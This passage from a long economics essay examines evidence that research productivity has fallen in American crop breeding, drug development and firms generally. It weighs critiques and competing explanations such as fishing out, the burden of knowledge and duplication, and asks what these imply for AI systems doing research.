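| Cotton | 10.6-fold | 3.8-fold fall (3.4% a year) | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise (1.3% a year) |
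| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 11.7-fold fall (6.1% a year) | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold fall (3.3% a year) |

Research productivity in corn fell by a factor of 52.2 while effort rose by a factor of 23.0. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because yields were also growing more slowly, at less than half the 1969 rate by 2009. The same calculation shows that yield growth roughly halved for wheat, rose by about a quarter for soybeans and nearly tripled for cotton. Cotton is an exception on the broad measure because its yield growth accelerated and its research effort rose unusually little. These comparisons depend heavily on growth rates at the two ends of the period, so the result for cotton may partly reflect slow growth at the start. But it is a real exception to Bloom and colleagues' claim that research productivity is falling almost everywhere they look.

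The 12-fold figure for corn is a better guide than the 52-fold one. Farmers' yields rose for several reasons, including better pesticides, so comparing the whole rise with seed research alone leaves out some of the research that produced it. Seed research also started from a small base. Total effort on corn rose only 5.3-fold while the seed part rose 23-fold, so seeds can't have accounted for more than about a quarter of the total in 1969. The rapid growth in seed research was partly a shift in emphasis, as companies and government moved into breeding and biotechnology.

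Both versions are estimates. According to the 2019 appendix, figures for private research covered all crops together, so Bloom and colleagues divided them using each crop's estimated share in eight scattered years between 1960 and 2001, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. Nobody had recorded how companies divided their crop protection research among crops, so Bloom and colleagues averaged three related measures. For public research, they joined two sources. In 1997, the only year both sources cover, the newer one gave about 60% of the spending in the older one, so they scaled the older figures down to match. If that adjustment were entirely wrong, corn seed research would have risen at least about 14-fold, instead of 23-fold.

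The appendix also gives results for American farming as a whole, with agricultural TFP as the output. With GDP per person in place of the graduate wage, research productivity fell by 2.4% a year between 1970 and 2007, much more slowly than for most of the individual crops. That fits the idea that research has spread into new areas, such as machinery and livestock, where returns may have held up better. But when Bloom and colleagues compare American farm productivity with agricultural research worldwide, research productivity falls by 4.7% a year between 1980 and 2010. American farmers can use discoveries made abroad, so the domestic figure may understate the decline.

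### Research that keeps yields from falling

Insects, weeds and plant diseases evolve. A wheat variety that resists a fungus may lose its protection after some years as the fungus adapts, and breeders then need a new variety just to keep the yield where it was. Plant scientists call this maintenance breeding. It adds to research effort but not to yield growth, because it only prevents a loss.

Suppose pests would cut yields by 1% a year if breeders did nothing, and yields actually grow by 1.5%. Breeders have then contributed 2.5% a year, but the statistics show only 1.5%. If that proportion never changes, measured research productivity is too low in every year, but its trend is correct. The trend is wrong only if the share of research spent on maintenance changes. If a tenth of corn researchers worked on preventing losses in 1969 and half did in 2009 (invented figures), the productivity of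 those trying to raise yields would have fallen by a factor of 6.7, not 12.

Maintenance is also hard to measure directly. Plant scientists usually estimate genetic progress by growing old and new varieties side by side and comparing the harvests. Moser (2026) reports in *Reported crop yield gains from breeding may be overstated* that an international team found this method cannot clearly separate higher yield potential from maintenance breeding in wheat. An old variety grown today faces diseases that have had decades to adapt to it, so it yields less than it once did, and the new variety looks like a bigger improvement than it is. Bloom and colleagues avoid this error by using the yields farmers actually obtained, but the finding suggests that a good part of breeders' work is maintenance.

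Whether maintenance research should count against research productivity depends on what the measure is for. A government that wants to know how many researchers it takes to raise yields by 1.5% a year should include maintenance researchers, because yields would grow more slowly without their work. Someone who wants to know whether new ideas for better crops are running out should exclude those researchers, if they can be identified.

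The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) object to the method on related grounds. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, they treat research as adding to a stock of knowledge that raises farm productivity for many years and gradually loses its value. They doubt that a fall in researchers' productivity explains the slowdown in farm productivity growth, even though the number of scientists and the spending on each have grown.

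If yields depend on such a stock, we should expect the ratio of yield growth to research effort to fall. Suppose yields rise by 0.2% for every 1% added to the stock of useful knowledge. For yields to grow steadily, the stock must grow by a steady percentage, and research spending must grow with it. Research productivity, measured as yield growth divided by effort, would then fall every year even if each researcher added as much knowledge as ever. Bloom and colleagues would still be right that a constant number of researchers could not sustain the growth, but they would have less support for saying that each idea had become harder to find.

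Long lags between research and its effect on yields can also distort the comparison. Bloom and colleagues match research with yields over the following five years, but a new variety may take much longer to develop and spread. If research effort had grown at a steady rate, the delay would not affect the trend, because using effort from twenty years earlier would lower every figure by the same proportion. Research budgets don't grow that smoothly, so some of the measured decline in research productivity could come from matching yields with the wrong year's research.

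### American farms since 2009

US farm productivity growth has weakened since Bloom and colleagues' crop series ended. Their figures imply growth of about 1.7% a year between 1970 and 2007, while the Sustainability Alliance's summary of the 2025 GAP Report on agricultural productivity gives a more recent average decline of 0.05% a year. The two estimates may rest on different methods, and the recent one may reflect a few bad seasons, but the gap is large.

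When growth is zero or negative, the ratio stops being useful. Research productivity is then zero or negative too, as if the country's agricultural scientists had achieved nothing or done harm. More likely, their work offset losses from pests, drought and heat. The GAP Report attributes slower growth worldwide partly to climate pressure, low investment in research and the slow spread of new technology.

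Research spending may also have fallen. The US government cut its spending on agricultural research by a third between 2000 and 2020, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Are U.S. Crop Yields Declining?*. If that figure is adjusted only for consumer prices, research effort will have fallen further. Company research, which Bloom and colleagues also count, may have made up part of the difference. A slowdown after a cut in research is not by itself evidence that research has become less productive, because research productivity stays constant if yield growth and research effort fall in the same proportion. Yield growth appears to have fallen by much more than a third, but weather, long lags and maintenance make it hard to say how much of the rest of the fall is due to researchers finding less.

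The same article cites a 2023 study estimating that doubling public investment in agricultural research could raise farm output by 69.5%. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, commissioned the study, and such a large effect calls for caution. But even a much smaller effect would mean that additional research still pays for itself. Research can be an excellent investment even when its productivity, measured here in terms of percentage growth, is low, because a one per cent gain on a large harvest is worth a great deal.

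### What chips and crops have in common

In both fields, growth continued for about forty years while research effort rose several times over. Research productivity fell at similar yearly rates, 6.8% for chips and 6.2% for corn, but the increase in researchers needed for each doubling was very different. Each doubling of transistor counts took about 14% more researchers than the last. For corn, even on the broad measure, the fitted rate at which research becomes harder implies that doubling yields once while keeping the same yearly growth takes about 23 times as many researchers.

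Bloom and colleagues chose these technologies largely because they could measure them. Nintil notes that they passed over lighting and the human genome project as harder cases. This kind of study requires a field with a stable unit of progress, separate records of research spending, and several decades of history. Chips and the four crops were therefore already well established when the series began, and successful enough that firms and governments kept funding research on them.

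This selection can bias the result in either direction. Young fields have too little history to be included, and their easiest discoveries may still lie ahead, so leaving them out may make research look less productive than it is overall. Fields that stalled are also missing, such as aircraft speed, where Bloom and colleagues suggest research becomes harder especially quickly. Including it would have made the average decline steeper. The cases are not enough to tell which bias is larger.

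Studying only a few products can miss innovation elsewhere. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to all American firms with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D fell among listed companies between 1977 and 2017 but rose across all firms. Manufacturers received most patents in the 1970s but less than a third by the 2010s, and their share of the most influential patents fell from 73% to 12%. Many of the new ideas came from firms in information and professional services, which are unlikely to appear in a study of chips and crops. This problem especially affects the chip estimates, because Bloom and colleagues took their R&D figures mostly from the accounts of listed manufacturers.

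Patents, however, are a different kind of output from crop yields or transistor counts. A firm can patent more each year while each patent raises productivity by a smaller percentage. Fort and colleagues caution that patents represent only some ideas. Their results make it risky to generalise from old manufacturing industries to all research, but they do not show that doubling a transistor count became easier. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy considers the same case studies alongside evidence from other fields and concludes that improving a technology usually takes more and more R&D.

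Neither industry went several decades with a constant number of researchers. In chips, research effort grew almost continuously, and in crops it was higher in 2009 than in 1969 on every measure. Bloom and colleagues infer from the falling ratio of growth to research effort that growth would have slowed if effort had stopped rising. The inference is reasonable, but they had no period of constant effort in which to observe the slowdown, so their estimate of its speed depends on the formula they fit to the data.

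## Drug development and medical research

Medical progress is harder to measure than progress in chips or crops. A count of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a cure the same weight as a slightly better pill, so researchers have measured the output of medical research in years of life saved as well as in number of drugs. Productivity fell for decades on almost every version of these measures, although drug approvals have recovered since about 2010.

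### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), the equity analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, as Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* reports. They named the pattern Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards.

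Sixty years contain nearly seven halvings, so the ratio should have fallen about a hundredfold by 2010. Scannell gives the same figure in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. The number of new drugs did not fall, with the FDA approving 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, but the industry spent far more on each one. Over the same decades, many of the tools of drug research became far cheaper, including DNA sequencing, automated screening of compounds and computational chemistry. A good explanation of Eroom's law has to account for the rising cost of each drug despite these cheaper tools.

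Scannell acknowledges weaknesses in the data, comparing the long series to Frankenstein's monster because it was stitched together from datasets that changed over time. FDA approval also requires different evidence today than it did in the 1960s, so the unit of output has changed. A few drugs are worth far more than the rest, which makes averages misleading.

Company accounts support the trend, though only for recent decades. In the early 1960s the drug industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending, but R&D spending now exceeds net income. For a long time profits grew fast enough to make up for the rising cost of each drug, but since around 2000 they have not. The returns that listed US drug and biotechnology firms earn on their owners' capital have fallen to about the level of other industries. Scannell's figures for these returns cover nearly all such firms, so they largely avoid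 the bias of following only companies that were once unusually successful.

### New drugs per researcher

Bloom and colleagues made a similar calculation for 1970 to 2014, using the R&D spending that members of the American drug industry's trade association reported. Research effort, which they again measured by dividing spending by the graduate wage, rose 9-fold. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, so it fell 5-fold over the whole period, or 3.5% a year. These figures imply that the FDA approved about 1.8 times as many drugs in 2014 as in 1970.

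Eroom's law would predict a steeper fall by 2007, about 17-fold. Some of the gap probably comes from dividing by wages instead of adjusting for prices. If graduate wages outpaced inflation by 1% a year, dividing by wages would reduce a 17-fold fall to about 12-fold. The two calculations also use different records of spending, and the trade association's figures leave out research that foreign companies do abroad.

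The 5-fold and 11-fold figures are not comparable with the 18-fold fall for computer chips, which refers to percentage growth. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues count approvals, so the 11-fold figure means that producing one drug took eleven times as many researchers in 2007 as in 1970. The fall would have been larger on a percentage measure, because a steady flow of approvals adds a smaller percentage each year as the stock of drugs grows. Thirty new drugs a year add 3% to a stock of a thousand but only 1.5% to a stock of two thousand. Bloom and colleagues chose the count as the cautious option because annual approvals had shown very little trend.

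They also accept that the number of drugs approved is a crude measure of ideas. Only two or three of the drugs approved in a typical year become commercial successes, and the count combines research on unrelated diseases. They therefore looked at deaths from particular diseases.

### Years of life saved

Bloom and colleagues estimate how many years of life people gain when cancer or heart disease becomes less deadly. They multiply the disease's share of all deaths, the average number of years lost by someone who dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, each person who dies of it loses 20 years, and its death rate falls by 2%, the average person gains 0.25 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.1 years, or 100 years for every 1,000 people. In their data, the gain for all cancers peaked at just over 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990 and fell to about 60 in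 the 2000s. They measure gains in years instead of percentages because life expectancy has risen by a roughly fixed number of years per decade.

Few records show how much money goes to research on each disease. Bloom and colleagues instead count the articles in PubMed, a database of medical publications, that its librarians have labelled with the disease. A narrower version counts only articles that report clinical trials. These counts serve as a proxy for the effort that goes into reducing deaths, although economists usually treat publications as an output of research. A 2017 study by Lichtenberg gives the approach some support, finding a sizeable correlation between the number of publications on a type of cancer and later mortality from it.

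The last column of the table is calculated from the others and shows how the yearly gain in years of life changed between the first and last year.

| Disease and period | Rise in publications | Fall in productivity per publication | Rise in clinical trials | Fall in productivity per trial | Change in years of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.9-fold rise |
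| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold | 28% fall |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold | 4% fall |

Both productivity figures divide the same years of life saved by a measure of research, so they differ only because articles reporting trials increased faster than articles in general. The increase was about four times as large for cancer and nearly five times as large for heart disease. Medicine came to rely more on trials, and dividing by trials alone counts that shift as extra effort. Similarly, the decline for corn looks steeper when measured against seed research, which grew much faster than total research on the crop.

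Total publications match the output better than clinical trials do, since laboratory work, surgery and screening also save lives. But publication counts are a poor measure of effort. If researchers now write more articles each, publications have grown faster than research, and productivity has fallen by less than the publication-based estimate. Counting trials may understate the growth in effort, because a trial with 50 patients counts the same as one with 10,000, and the average trial may have grown. The true figure may therefore lie outside the range of the two estimates. The database also covers research worldwide, while the deaths are American.

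On the broader measure, the productivity of cancer research as a whole fell by an average of only 0.6% a year between 1975 and 2006. It rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so a study that ended in 1985 would have found rising productivity. In 1985 each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over 1. For breast cancer the number fell from about 16 to less than 1. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may become easier to find before they become harder.

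The measures of output also have problems. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues use the share of patients aged 50 and over who die within five years of diagnosis. Wider screening can lower that share without helping anyone live longer, because an earlier diagnosis starts the five years sooner. Changes in screening could therefore account for some of the gains of the 1980s and some of the fall that followed. For heart disease, they use deaths among everyone aged 55 to 64. This avoids the screening problem, but it means that the benefits of anything that makes fewer people ill, including less smoking, are counted as gains from medical research.

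### The recovery since 2010

The number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose modestly. Scannell cites a 2020 study by Ringel and colleagues, which found that as approvals rose, fewer patients were eligible for each new drug, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases. He attributes much of the change to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build a laboratory model that behaves like the real illness. Genetic methods have helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes matter less.

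Drug approvals have stayed at their higher level. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports 50 novel drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, against an average of about 47 a year since 2016. A drug is "novel" if its active ingredient had not previously been sold in the United States. The average since 2007 is 38, which implies just under 30 a year between 2007 and 2015. The agency had matched its 2025 total by 9 October 2026, according to the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). An unofficial tracker, Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), counted 57 by 24 November, more than in any full year since 2018.

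The number of drugs approved in a single year is a poor measure of current research. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counted 26 novel approvals in the first half of 2026, against 19 a year earlier, although the FDA had lost staff and repeatedly changed leaders. A regulatory consultant told BioSpace that approvals lag behind conditions inside the agency. They lag much further behind research, so the drugs approved in 2026 reflect discoveries and investments made many years earlier.

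Approvals have levelled off since about 2017, so productivity falls whenever spending grows. If the industry's inflation-adjusted R&D budget grew by 4% a year (an invented figure), the number of drugs approved per dollar would fall by about a third in a decade. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* says that Scannell has recently shown the decline continuing. His earlier finding of an uptick could also be right if approvals rose once, to a higher level, while spending kept growing. A temporary recovery also fits the Bloom series, in which productivity roughly doubled between 2007 and 2014 but remained far below its 1970 level.

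Drug companies' own cost figures also suggest that research productivity is falling. Undark notes that some firms now say a new medicine routinely costs them more than a billion dollars to develop. These figures are weak evidence, however, because they depend on how a company divides the cost of its failures among its successes.

The FDA's figures on successful applications do not help much either. In 2025 it approved 46 novel drugs, 39 of them at the first attempt, and sent letters declining to approve 18 novel drugs in their current form. These figures cover only drugs whose developers had finished their trials and thought the results good enough to submit. The expensive failures mostly happen earlier, when a drug that worked in the laboratory does not help patients.

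The value of each approval is also unclear. Half of the novel drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, which affect fewer than 200,000 Americans each. *Characterizing the Drug Development Pipeline for Precision Medicines* also notes that drugs designed for particular genetic groups tend to have smaller markets. If approvals per dollar double while the number of patients eligible for each drug halves, the industry reaches no more patients per dollar than before. But those patients often had no treatment at all, and a drug for them may add more years of life per person than another pill for high blood pressure.

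The drugs counted in these totals vary widely in novelty and market size. The 2025 total includes a new injectable version of Keytruda, an established cancer drug, as well as the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a life-threatening inherited disease. The 2026 total includes Foundayo, an obesity treatment with a potentially enormous market, and Zycubo, for the very rare Menkes disease. The count also leaves out most vaccines and gene therapies, which a separate centre at the FDA reviews. Including that centre's approvals brings the 2025 total to 58.

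The share of approved drugs that work in a new way has at least held steady. The FDA classed 20 of the 46 new drugs it approved in 2025 as the first to work in their particular way. BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) found that the number of such drugs was flat between 2024 and 2025, whether it looked at biological targets, types of treatment or diseases.

### Scarcer ideas or dearer proof

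The number of drugs per dollar could fall because researchers have fewer good ideas, or because it costs more to find out which ideas work. Scannell thinks proposals for new drugs are plentiful. Chemists can make a practically unlimited number of compounds, and biologists know of many targets in the body that no drug yet acts on. He thinks the difficulty is in showing that a proposal helps patients and then earning money from it.

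Existing drugs are a large part of why new ones are hard to develop. When a patent expires, other companies can sell generic versions, often for about a tenth of the price of a new branded drug. Generics have grown from a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. A new drug has to beat a cheap one that already works, so companies leave the fields where research succeeded and move to those where it has mostly failed. Companies launched nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s.

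Good existing drugs also make trials of new ones bigger. Suppose that 20% of untreated patients have a heart attack during a trial, and a first drug halves that to 10%. Under the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial needs about 200 patients in each group to show this. A second drug halves the remaining risk, from 10% to 5%. Doctors can't ethically withhold the first drug, so the company has to test the second against it, which takes about 430 patients in each group. Testing a third drug that halves the risk again, to 2.5%, takes about 900 in each group.

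Each of these drugs halves the remaining risk of a heart attack, so they are equally good ideas in proportional terms. But the third drug's trial needs more than four times as many patients as the first drug's, and the third drug prevents only a quarter as many heart attacks per person treated. Research productivity falls whether the output is drugs or lives saved, even though researchers have not become worse at finding ideas. Cost per patient may also have risen, which would lower productivity further.

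Generics can't explain all of Eroom's law, because health systems began to favour them only in the 1980s and drugs per dollar had been falling since 1950. In the earlier decades, changes in what doctors and regulators would accept probably mattered more. Scannell writes that many patients in the 1950s and 1960s served as "experimental material" in ways that would cause horror today, and that this may have been extremely productive. If so, some of the measured decline came from protecting patients and learning more about drugs before selling them. But each tightening of the rules lowers productivity only once, so regulation could explain sixty years of decline only if standards had repeatedly become stricter.

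Regulators can also lower the cost of proving that a drug works. In 2025, 72% of novel drugs went through at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development and review. The agency approved Vanrafia, a kidney drug, through one of these programmes because the drug reduces the protein in patients' urine, a sign of kidney damage. The company did not first have to show that the drug made kidney failure less common. Lower costs of this kind could account for part of the recovery since 2010, and they would raise the number of approvals without any improvement in research.

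The amount of evidence a drug needs can change even while a company is collecting it. BioSpace's *Through flux and fluidity, FDA keeps coming back to rare disease* (2026) describes uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease. Senior FDA officials had insisted on a large trial in which some patients would undergo sham surgery. After those officials left in the spring of 2026, the agency agreed that three years of data from an early trial could support an application. This probably greatly reduced the cost of proving that the therapy worked, although the therapy itself had not changed.

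Scannell puts much of the remaining blame on the tests researchers run before giving a drug to people, such as experiments on animals and cells. He calls a test's ability to rank drugs by how well they work in patients its "predictive validity", and argues that this usually matters more than the number of drugs tested. Suppose a company has 10,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 would work in patients. A good laboratory test passes 80 of those 100 and 5% of the rest, so the company takes 575 drugs into trials to find 80 that work, or about 7 trials for each success. A poor test passes 40 of the 100 and 30% of the rest, so the company runs 3,010 trials to find 40 drugs, or about 75 for each success. Using the poor test on ten times as many candidates would find ten times as many drugs, but each would still take about 75 trials.

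Cheaper sequencing and faster screening could fail to make new drugs cheaper because they increase the number of candidates, while human trials account for much of the cost. The tests in use may also have become worse. Good animal models for bacterial infections and high blood pressure led to effective drugs, which became cheap generics, and companies then had little reason to keep using the models. Researchers have no good model for the diseases that remain, such as advanced Alzheimer's and many cancers that have spread. A poor model can stay in use for decades because it never leads to the successful drug that would make it unnecessary.

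Companies have little incentive to build better laboratory models. They can patent a new molecule, but once an early trial proves that a biological mechanism matters, competitors can use that knowledge without paying for the model behind it. In 2018, around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials on the basis of laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

Whether ideas for drugs are getting harder to find depends on what counts as an idea. Proposals for drugs are as easy to produce as ever, perhaps easier, but treatments that work and improve on existing ones are much harder to find, partly because researchers dealt with the more tractable diseases first. Bloom and colleagues measure successful treatments, so their figures reflect both the rising cost of proving that treatments work and any shortage of ideas.

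Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term, because it had made the most progress in chemistry, which rarely holds drug development back. For poorly treated diseases, he argued, the biological data were too unreliable to train accurate systems. AI has improved enormously since he wrote this in the early 2020s, and better systems might get more out of the existing data or help design laboratory models that predict patients' responses. But his objection concerned the data as much as the software, and collecting better data would still require slow and expensive experiments.

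## Why output per researcher falls

Scannell argues that proposed drugs are plentiful but proving that they work is expensive, and there is a similar argument about research as a whole. Some economists think earlier discoveries have used up the easiest ideas. Others blame the way the research workforce has grown, and others think that researchers find as many ideas as ever but the economy gets less growth from them. The cause matters for forecasts about AI, because AI systems doing research will face the same difficulty as people if progress itself makes research harder, but will largely avoid it if the difficulty is the time it takes to educate a scientist.

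### How widespread the decline is

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in listed American firms fell by roughly 9 to 10% a year on average, and that it fell in more than 85% of the firms they could follow for three or four decades.

How fast firms' research productivity has fallen depends on how their output is measured. Over three decades, it fell 14.5% a year measured by employment, 11.1% by sales and 4.5% by sales per worker. Bloom and colleagues prefer sales or employment, because a firm with better ideas usually expands instead of earning more per worker. The 4.5% rate is the closest to the decline for the whole economy.

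In 2020, Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method to firms in Germany and China. According to Nintil, they found the same pattern, as did the firm-level studies that the OECD collected. So causes specific to the United States, such as its patent law, can't be the whole explanation. The Chinese evidence is harder to interpret because some R&D spending there may produce few new ideas. Fort and colleagues cite a 2022 study finding that Chinese firms whose research leads to patents become more productive than firms that do research without getting patents.

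Research productivity also fell on measures that do not depend on TFP, such as bushels per acre, transistors per chip and deaths from heart disease. So even if TFP is too poor a measure of ideas to show a decline, as critics such as Guzey and colleagues would say, there is still a decline to explain.

### Fishing out

Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, which leaves harder ones for their successors. Improvements also become rarer when the search is random. Suppose a chemist tests compounds in no particular order and counts a result only if it beats every earlier one. The tenth compound has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The first thousand tests produce about 7.5 improvements on average, and the next nine thousand add only 2.3, although the chemist works as well as ever.

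Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β, the usual measure of fishing out, are positive for every case except cotton on the broad measure of research effort. The positive estimates range from 0.2 for chips to 4.5 for corn, or 7.2 for corn if only seed research counts.

Fort and colleagues object that this is weak evidence. Bloom and colleagues calculate β from the decline it is supposed to explain, so some value will always fit. A different β for each field and period is also hard to reconcile with an equation in which β is a constant. Fort and colleagues know of no study that directly links slower growth to the growing stock of knowledge.

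Fort and colleagues' own data contain a more direct sign of fishing out. They count "breakthrough" patents, which are worded differently from earlier patents but similarly to later ones. The number surged in the late 1980s and 1990s, when personal computers and the internet were new, then fell sharply and had begun to recover by the end of the period. New fields seem to yield a burst of important ideas and then mature. Such bursts also limit how much fishing out can explain, because a new field brings new ideas to find. Researchers can also find new uses for old material. Fort and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teng of the drug industry, where chemists now discover fewer new functional groups of atoms but make up for it by combining known ones.

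Better tools also work against fishing out. Nintil points out that a modern particle collider is far more complex than the Curies' laboratory, but that physicists now have computers and materials the Curies lacked. According to Nintil, there is no obvious reason why problems should become harder faster than tools improve. The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find* similarly argues that growth depends on the balance between harder ideas and better ways of finding them, and that growth has accelerated over the long run. However, it counts increases in total research inputs among the improvements, so long-run acceleration is compatible with each researcher achieving less.

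Fishing out would affect AI systems doing research as much as human researchers, because it depends on which ideas remain. An AI system that tests compounds ten times as fast as the chemist would reach the ten-thousandth compound ten times sooner, but it would still find only 2.3 improvements between the thousandth compound and the ten-thousandth. It would do better if it could predict which compounds to test, or open a new field.

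### The burden of knowledge

Scientists have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn. They can respond by spending longer in education, or by specialising and working in larger teams. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, Bloom's co-author) called this the burden of knowledge in 2009. He found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and that research teams were growing.

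A later start probably explains little of the measured decline. An inventor who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a career. But R&D budgets mostly pay for researchers while they are employed, so years spent studying beforehand barely affect progress per unit of research effort. Larger teams matter more. If an invention that once took one person now takes three, output per researcher falls by two thirds. Even that would explain only a small part of the 41-fold fall in the American figures.

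Larger teams don't necessarily mean a heavier burden of knowledge. Teams may also grow because cheaper communication makes it easier to work together, or because some projects are bigger. Fort and colleagues add that Jones connects his findings to economic growth through a model, and does not show in the data that larger teams or inventors' later first patents slowed growth.

AI systems could avoid most of this burden. A developer trains a model once and can then run many copies with the same knowledge, whereas every new generation of scientists has to start from the beginning. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that by early 2023 the best language models already had more general knowledge than any living person. Broad knowledge is not expertise at the edge of a field, but a project that spans several fields would need fewer specialists if it used a system with both. If the burden of knowledge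 explains much of the decline, estimates based on human researchers will understate what AI can add.

### Duplication

When many teams work at once, some of them pursue the same idea. Suppose a field has 100 discoveries within reach and each team picks one at random. Fifty teams make about 40 different discoveries, 100 teams make about 63, and 200 teams make about 87. The last hundred teams together add about as many discoveries as the second fifty.

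Bloom and colleagues allow for duplicated work by assuming that doubling the number of researchers brings only 1.7 times as much progress. Under that assumption, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8% in chips, by 5.2% instead of 6.2% in corn, and by 2.0% instead of 3.5% in drugs. For cancer, measured by publications, a small decline becomes a small rise. This much duplication would explain between a sixth and two fifths of the decline in chips, corn and drugs.

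Data on individual firms also show diminishing returns. Fort and colleagues estimate that in the late 1970s, a firm that increased its R&D by 10% could expect about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, the figure had risen to 4.6%. Both are well below 10%, but the figure should have fallen if duplication inside firms were a growing problem. These estimates are not causal, and they miss duplication between firms, where patent races are most likely to waste effort.

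AIs that do research could also duplicate each other's work, and a sudden increase in their number would probably make this worse. Identical copies of a model may be more likely than people to have the same idea at the same time. But a developer can give each copy a different task and share every result with all the others, including failures, which competing laboratories rarely do.

### Less able recruits

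If employers hire the most talented researchers first, each later recruit is less able, and average output falls as the profession grows. Suppose a person's research ability halves each time their rank among potential researchers is 16 times lower, so that the 1,600th-best is half as good as the 100th-best. Doubling the number of researchers then raises their combined ability only 1.7-fold. The duplication assumption above gives the same result, but here no two researchers do the same work. We therefore can't separate duplication from falling ability using only figures on headcount and progress.

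Ekerdt and Wu (2024) modelled this process with workers who differ in ability and choose between research and production. As Fort and colleagues summarise it, measured productivity per researcher falls temporarily, while a growing share of workers moves into research. Average ability stops falling once research's share of the workforce levels off, even if the number of researchers keeps growing with the population, because a larger population also has more talented people. If this effect is important, a forecast that extends the past decline indefinitely will be too pessimistic.

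Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment already allows for less able recruits, but only if pay reflects ability. Nintil thinks it may in industry but not in universities, where a researcher who contributes little can earn as much as a brilliant one. Less able recruits should therefore affect the economy-wide figures more than those for chips. Nintil also quotes a list of possible explanations by the blogger Scott Alexander, which includes an extreme version of this idea, that only the top researchers produce ideas that raise productivity. In that case, most of the measured growth in research effort would have been irrelevant.

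AI researchers would not have this problem, because the millionth copy of a model is as capable as the first.

### Too little equipment and basic research

Researchers also need laboratories, instruments and computers. Fort and colleagues cite recent work by Growiec and colleagues and by Ekerdt suggesting that research labour and research equipment are complements, so that more of one adds little without more of the other. If a laboratory hires ten more biologists but buys no more microscopes, they have to wait their turn to use one, and output per researcher falls even if there is no shortage of ideas.

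Basic research may work similarly, by supplying the discoveries that companies later develop. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the decline in publicly funded research as a share of American GDP may have lowered research productivity generally, but they do not test this.

AI would relieve a shortage of researchers but not a shortage of equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept a version of this point, since they expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. AI systems also need computers, which may compete with other research equipment for the same budget.

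### Is growth the problem, not ideas?

Bloom and colleagues compare research effort directly with growth. Fort and colleagues use Census records of American firms from 1977 onwards to test two links separately, one between research spending and patents and the other between patents and growth.

They find that the first step has not weakened. Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level across all firms, and the rise would probably have looked larger if they had divided spending by wages. They also estimated, in 18 ways, whether a typical firm obtained fewer patents over time from the same research input. The number fell significantly in only two of the 18 estimates, though one of those was the simplest, which compared patents granted with R&D spending.

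For the second step, they compared the growth in each firm's stock of patents over five years with the growth in its sales per worker. In 1977–82, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. In 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. This link should have weakened if firms were patenting ever more trivial ideas.

Fort and colleagues then estimated how much of patenting firms' sales growth came from patents and how much from other sources. The table averages their five-year figures over two longer periods.

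| Source of sales growth (percentage points per five years) | 1977–2002 | 2002–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Growth in employment | 5.6 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | 3.3 |

The contribution from patents hardly changed while total growth fell by almost three quarters. This is the best evidence that the slowdown came from something other than a shortage of ideas. But about two thirds of the fall came from patenting firms no longer adding workers, which is weak evidence about productivity. The early figure for total growth is also somewhat too high, because the Census began to cover finance in 1992, which inflates measured growth in the preceding five years. The part of growth in sales per worker that patents don't explain rose until the early 1990s and then returned to roughly its 1977–82 level.

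A longer series than Fort and colleagues' might not show a steady rise, because their records begin just after earlier declines. Economists had found falling numbers of patents per researcher in the 1970s, and a 1984 study of 128 firms found that the response of patents to R&D weakened between 1968 and 1974.

### How productive research can add less growth

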